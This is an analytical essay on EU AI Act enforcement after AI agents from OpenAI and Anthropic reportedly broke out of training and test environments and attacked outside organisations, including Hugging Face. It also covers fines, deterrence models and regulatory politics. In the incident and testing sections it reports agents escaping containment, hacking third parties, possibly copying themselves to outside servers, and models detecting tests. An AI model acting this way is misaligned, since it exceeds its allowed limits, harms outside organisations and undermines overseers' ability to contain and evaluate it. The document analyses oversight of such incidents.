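Mondaq places the Commission's powers to request information and conduct evaluations in Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, and the fines in Article 101. A request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can conduct an evaluation. It can impose a fine without going through every step, because ignoring a request or obstructing an evaluation is already a violation.

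The €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion, 3 percent is $1.95 billion, or 1,950 times California's maximum for a violation. The real ceiling would probably be lower, because the company has grown so fast that its turnover for a full year is well below the annualised figure. In the earlier example, a developer gained about $6.2 million by skipping a test and releasing a model a week early. A fine of $1.95 billion would deter that developer even if it saw only a 1-in-300 chance of paying. If the violation were worth $620 million, the chance would have to be about 32 percent.

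The EU's problem is therefore closer to Schelling's, in which threats are too large to be believed, than to California's problem of fines that are too small. The Commission can reduce it by starting with smaller fines, as the EPA does.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its powers, but accounts of the date differ. The Mondaq article gives 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026) give 24 August.

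The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he was well placed to know when the letters came. The 29th was a Saturday, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, posted about AI Act enforcement on LinkedIn that weekend, so the later date may be when the public heard about the requests. On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them.

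Sources also seem to disagree about whether the companies had to answer. According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq says a company may decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if its answer misleads the AI Office. But that rule covers AI systems (finished products) that the AI Office supervises directly. Requests to model providers come under Article 91, and the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring one.

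Stan (2026) also reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusal is punishable on its own. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that requests would become mandatory in August. A model provider that treated the letter it received as optional because of the letter's title would therefore have taken a serious risk.

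One group of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other concerned training-data summaries and went to the companies without them. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission also wrote to Chinese companies, which weakens the charge that it uses the Act only against American ones.

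### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' attacks on outside organisations before the public heard of them, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic found its breaches on 24 July and announced them on 30 July, so the Commission learned of them within six days of their discovery. The Commission couldn't yet fine companies for failing to report such attacks, but the year of dialogues may have made the two companies more willing to contact it.

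On 9 October, the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control, whether humans can still monitor the newest models, and AI that improves itself. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing that report, Constantin (2026) writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. In a speech in Dublin the same day, Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, without naming the companies.

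A Commission spokesperson later described the questions, which Uuk summarises from the news site Rapporteur. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) says each company received two requests and that their replies arrived on 24 November. No other account confirms either detail, though two requests would be consistent with a general one in August and a specific one in October.

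Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January if the decision was delayed. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no proceedings by early December, and opening them would not mean that it had found a violation.

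If proceedings begin in January, almost six months will have passed since OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face attack. In that time, a company with six major releases a year would have released about three more models. Careful investigations take time, and the AI Office had formal powers for only part of this period. But a regulator that takes half a year to open a case can't rely on that case to stop the next release, so it would need to use its power to require mitigation in the meantime.

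### Whether the Act reaches testing before release

The Commission's case may depend on when the Act begins to apply to a model. The agents broke out during training and tests, and several of the models involved were unreleased. The Act exempts some research activities, and Constantin cites lawyers who say that it therefore does not cover testing.

Some of the strongest supporters of stricter rules agree with them. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a main architect of the law, complained that the Act covers neither research and development nor tests. They want to close the gap, but a developer could quote their complaint in its defence.

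Commission officials disagree, though they have described the Act's reach in different ways. One told reporters that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Act can apply from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Virkkunen made the broadest claim, that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

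The Commission has at least three ways to argue its case:

- The escape itself could end the exemption, since an agent that attacks a real company is no longer confined to a test. The weakness is that the duties fall on companies that put models on the market, and OpenAI had not offered its research model to anyone.
- The violation could be poor risk assessment inside the company. Bloomberg's sources mention this possibility, and KultureGeek notes that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks linked to the development of their models. This argument would reach earlier conduct, but the Commission would have to explain what remains of the research exemption.
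- Some of the models were already on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the Commission could argue that a provider's duties for a released model continue when the provider runs further tests on it. This is probably the safest argument, but it leaves out unreleased models.

One duty clearly begins before release, since providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. This gives some support to Virkkunen's view that the Act covers development, although a duty to report that a model exists is much narrower than a duty to test it safely.

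The incidents that the companies disclosed in July took place when the duties already applied but the Commission couldn't yet impose fines, so a company could also argue that the Commission may not punish conduct from that period. A failure that continued after 2 August would avoid this problem, and the questions about what the companies have changed since the incidents could help to show that one did.

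The choice between these arguments affects how well the Act deters. Suppose a developer saves 1 unit by isolating its test agents poorly, and the agents escape in one out of every 50 sets of tests. If only an escape counts as a violation, the penalty must exceed 50 units to deter this, even if the Commission detects every escape. If only one escape in three affects the EU, the penalty must exceed 150. If the rule instead covers isolation itself, and an inspector has a 20 percent chance of finding the weakness, any penalty above 5 is enough.

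A rule that applies only after an escape also forces the regulator to wait, which is a problem when the regulator can't undo the harm. Hugging Face could revoke its stolen credentials, but nobody could recall a dangerous model that had copied itself to outside servers.

If the companies won the argument in court, the Commission would keep its powers over released models but lose its clearest legal basis for questioning how developers contain unreleased ones. It might therefore prefer a settlement in which the companies accept stricter containment without conceding that the Act requires it. A settlement would improve safety sooner, but the next developer could raise the same objection.

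### Reasons to believe the threat

The AI Office is backed by a binding law, and it sent its first requests promptly, 22 days after its powers began. The law had fixed that start date years earlier, so companies could have noticed at once if the office had stayed idle.

The Commission has also enforced other laws against large technology companies. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million for violating the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. In September Google changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. In January the Commission had also opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). These cases are relevant because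 the Commission punished or investigated large American companies while the US government objected. They are weaker evidence of whether it would take a popular AI model off the market, which would affect many more European businesses than a fine does.

Outsiders can also make inaction harder. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model have a legal right to complain about its provider, and Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office grounds to open an inquiry. Supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank could avoid a confrontation by not opening a finding. The AI Office can still reject a complaint, but it can't then claim it was unaware of the problem.

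Even so, a developer should learn fairly little from the requests themselves. The Commission gives up almost nothing by asking questions, so a reluctant regulator would ask them too. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the Commission is determined to enforce the Act. A determined Commission would always send requests, and a reluctant one would send them 80 percent of the time. After receiving a request, the developer should raise its estimate that the Commission is determined to 56 percent. Suppose also that, after sending requests, a determined Commission would always open formal proceedings and a reluctant one would do so only 30 percent of the time. Opening proceedings would then raise the estimate to 81 percent.

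Other companies can learn from an enforcement step only if they know about it. The Commission at first did not disclose the recipients' names, and in the autumn it said that several unnamed providers had already complied with its demands. Paper mills responded to a fine on a neighbour because they knew about it. A published decision against one developer would probably do more to build the AI Office's reputation than another 30 confidential letters.

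### Reasons for doubt

The Commission has already reversed its position on part of the Act. Virkkunen opposed delaying it, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, but stressed that technical standards and national authorities had to be ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, the law that postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI. Companies that had bet on a delay were right, and those that had prepared for the original date had paid for compliance earlier than they needed to.

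Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay doesn't directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, which began on time. The Omnibus also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A developer could fairly conclude that the EU will give way when its own preparations are late, which is different from giving way to a company that breaks the rules.

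Pressure from the United States may be harder to resist. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase the tension. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also conducts the EU's trade negotiations. The officials who decide on a fine therefore answer to leaders who would have to deal with American retaliation, which leaves them more exposed to this pressure than an independent agency would be.

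The political balance shifted somewhat in November, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU hopes a weakened Trump will make a global agreement on AI easier to reach. That could embolden the Commission or tempt it to postpone a confrontation while it seeks American support for an agreement.

The Commission also wants the developers' help. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced in September that she would bring the leading laboratories together to support efforts to slow AI development. A regulator may hesitate to punish a company whose cooperation it needs on another matter.

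The United States can also affect what European officials can see. The US government had heavily restricted the distribution of Anthropic's Mythos model outside the country, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of negotiations before it could test the model. An unnamed European official told AFP that this could happen again. The AI Office can now demand access to a model, but if an American restriction forbids that access, the company may have to break either European or American rules. The EU's detection rate would then depend partly on US government decisions.

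Staffing also limits detection. The AI Office had more than 140 employees in the spring, over 40 of them in its safety unit. If frontier developers make 30 major releases a year, 40 people have about 16 person-months for each. That is enough to read documents closely and run some tests, but the same staff must also process incident reports, review the companies' replies and prepare legal cases. A report by the research group Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, roughly four times the size of the safety unit.

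The AI Office has a small staff and has to rely on what companies submit. It rejected the first documents from OpenAI and Anthropic as insufficient, which suggests that it reads them critically. But officials can notice a missing answer more easily than a false one. If a developer had six incidents and reports four, its reply looks complete. Fines for misleading answers deter underreporting only if the Commission has another way to find the omitted incidents.

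The Commission says it is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself. It would then depend less on companies' own results, though models that can detect when they are being tested would limit what it learns. Access to the developers' logs would be more useful for investigating the agent incidents, because the conduct has already happened.

### Escalation and the threat to leave

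A developer that objects to European rules can stop selling in Europe. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold include this option in a game between a government and AI companies, described on ProMarket, a University of Chicago site about economics and regulation. The government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, the companies comply or evade. The government can respond to evasion by tolerating it or increasing enforcement, and a company can finally withdraw from the market.

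The game can end with no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal. Lancieri and colleagues don't assign payoffs, but illustrative numbers show how the last moves determine the first. Suppose access to the European market is worth 10 to a company, compliance costs it 3, and the fine for evasion is 2.

| Outcome | Company | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 7 | 4 |
| Company evades and regulator tolerates it | 10 | −2 |
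| Regulator escalates and company pays and complies | 5 | 3 |
| Regulator escalates and company withdraws | 0 | −5 |

If the regulator escalates, the company stays, because it gets 5 by staying and 0 by leaving. Escalating therefore gives the regulator 3 instead of −2. The company foresees this and complies from the start, which gives it 7 instead of 5.

American pressure can reverse the result. If escalation brings retaliation that lowers the regulator's payoff by more than 5, the regulator prefers to tolerate evasion. The company then evades and gets a payoff of 10. Because the United States never has to retaliate, an observer might see an inactive regulator and a few unanswered letters without noticing that a threat had worked.

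A larger fine can also backfire. With a fine of 8, a company that paid and complied would be left with −1, so it would withdraw. The regulator would rather tolerate evasion (−2) than lose the company (−5), so the company can safely ignore the rule. Below 7, a higher fine helps deter evasion. When the company is unsure whether the regulator will escalate, a fine of 2 deters it only if it thinks the chance of escalation is at least 60 percent. With a fine of 6, a chance of one in three is enough.

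The Act's maximum fine probably isn't large enough to drive a frontier developer out of the EU. If a company earned 20 percent of its revenue in the EU and kept a quarter of that as profit, its European profit would be 5 percent of worldwide turnover. A fine of 3 percent of turnover would equal about seven months of that profit. A company that expects to sell in Europe for many years would lose far more by leaving.

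A threat to hold back a single product is more believable. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Meta and Apple, which blamed unclear law when they kept new AI models out of Europe or released them there late. A developer could likewise sell only its older models in the EU. European businesses, whose competitors elsewhere could use the newest model, might then put pressure on the Commission themselves.

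By December 2026 the game had reached the regulator's choice between escalation and tolerance. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the code, briefed the Commission and answered its questions, and had not openly refused to comply. "Evasion" for them would mean relying on the research exemption, which they may sincerely believe applies to them. The Commission can escalate by opening proceedings, or it can accept promises of better containment and leave the legal dispute unresolved.

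An agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can attack a server in Paris whether or not its developer has European customers. The agent incidents therefore differ from the game, in which Lancieri and colleagues assume that a company's withdrawal protects the country's citizens but deprives them of its technology. Withdrawal would leave the EU exposed to the same danger with less leverage over the company, so it would be worse for the regulator than the withdrawal of an ordinary product.

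Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the Act will become a worldwide standard like some earlier EU rules, because governments now treat AI as a matter of national strategy. They expect countries to set their own rules on most questions. Containment may be an exception, because a company that can sell different versions of a chatbot in Europe and America would still gain little from running two sets of safeguards for its internal tests. If the Commission got OpenAI or Anthropic to isolate test agents more securely, organisations outside Europe would benefit too.
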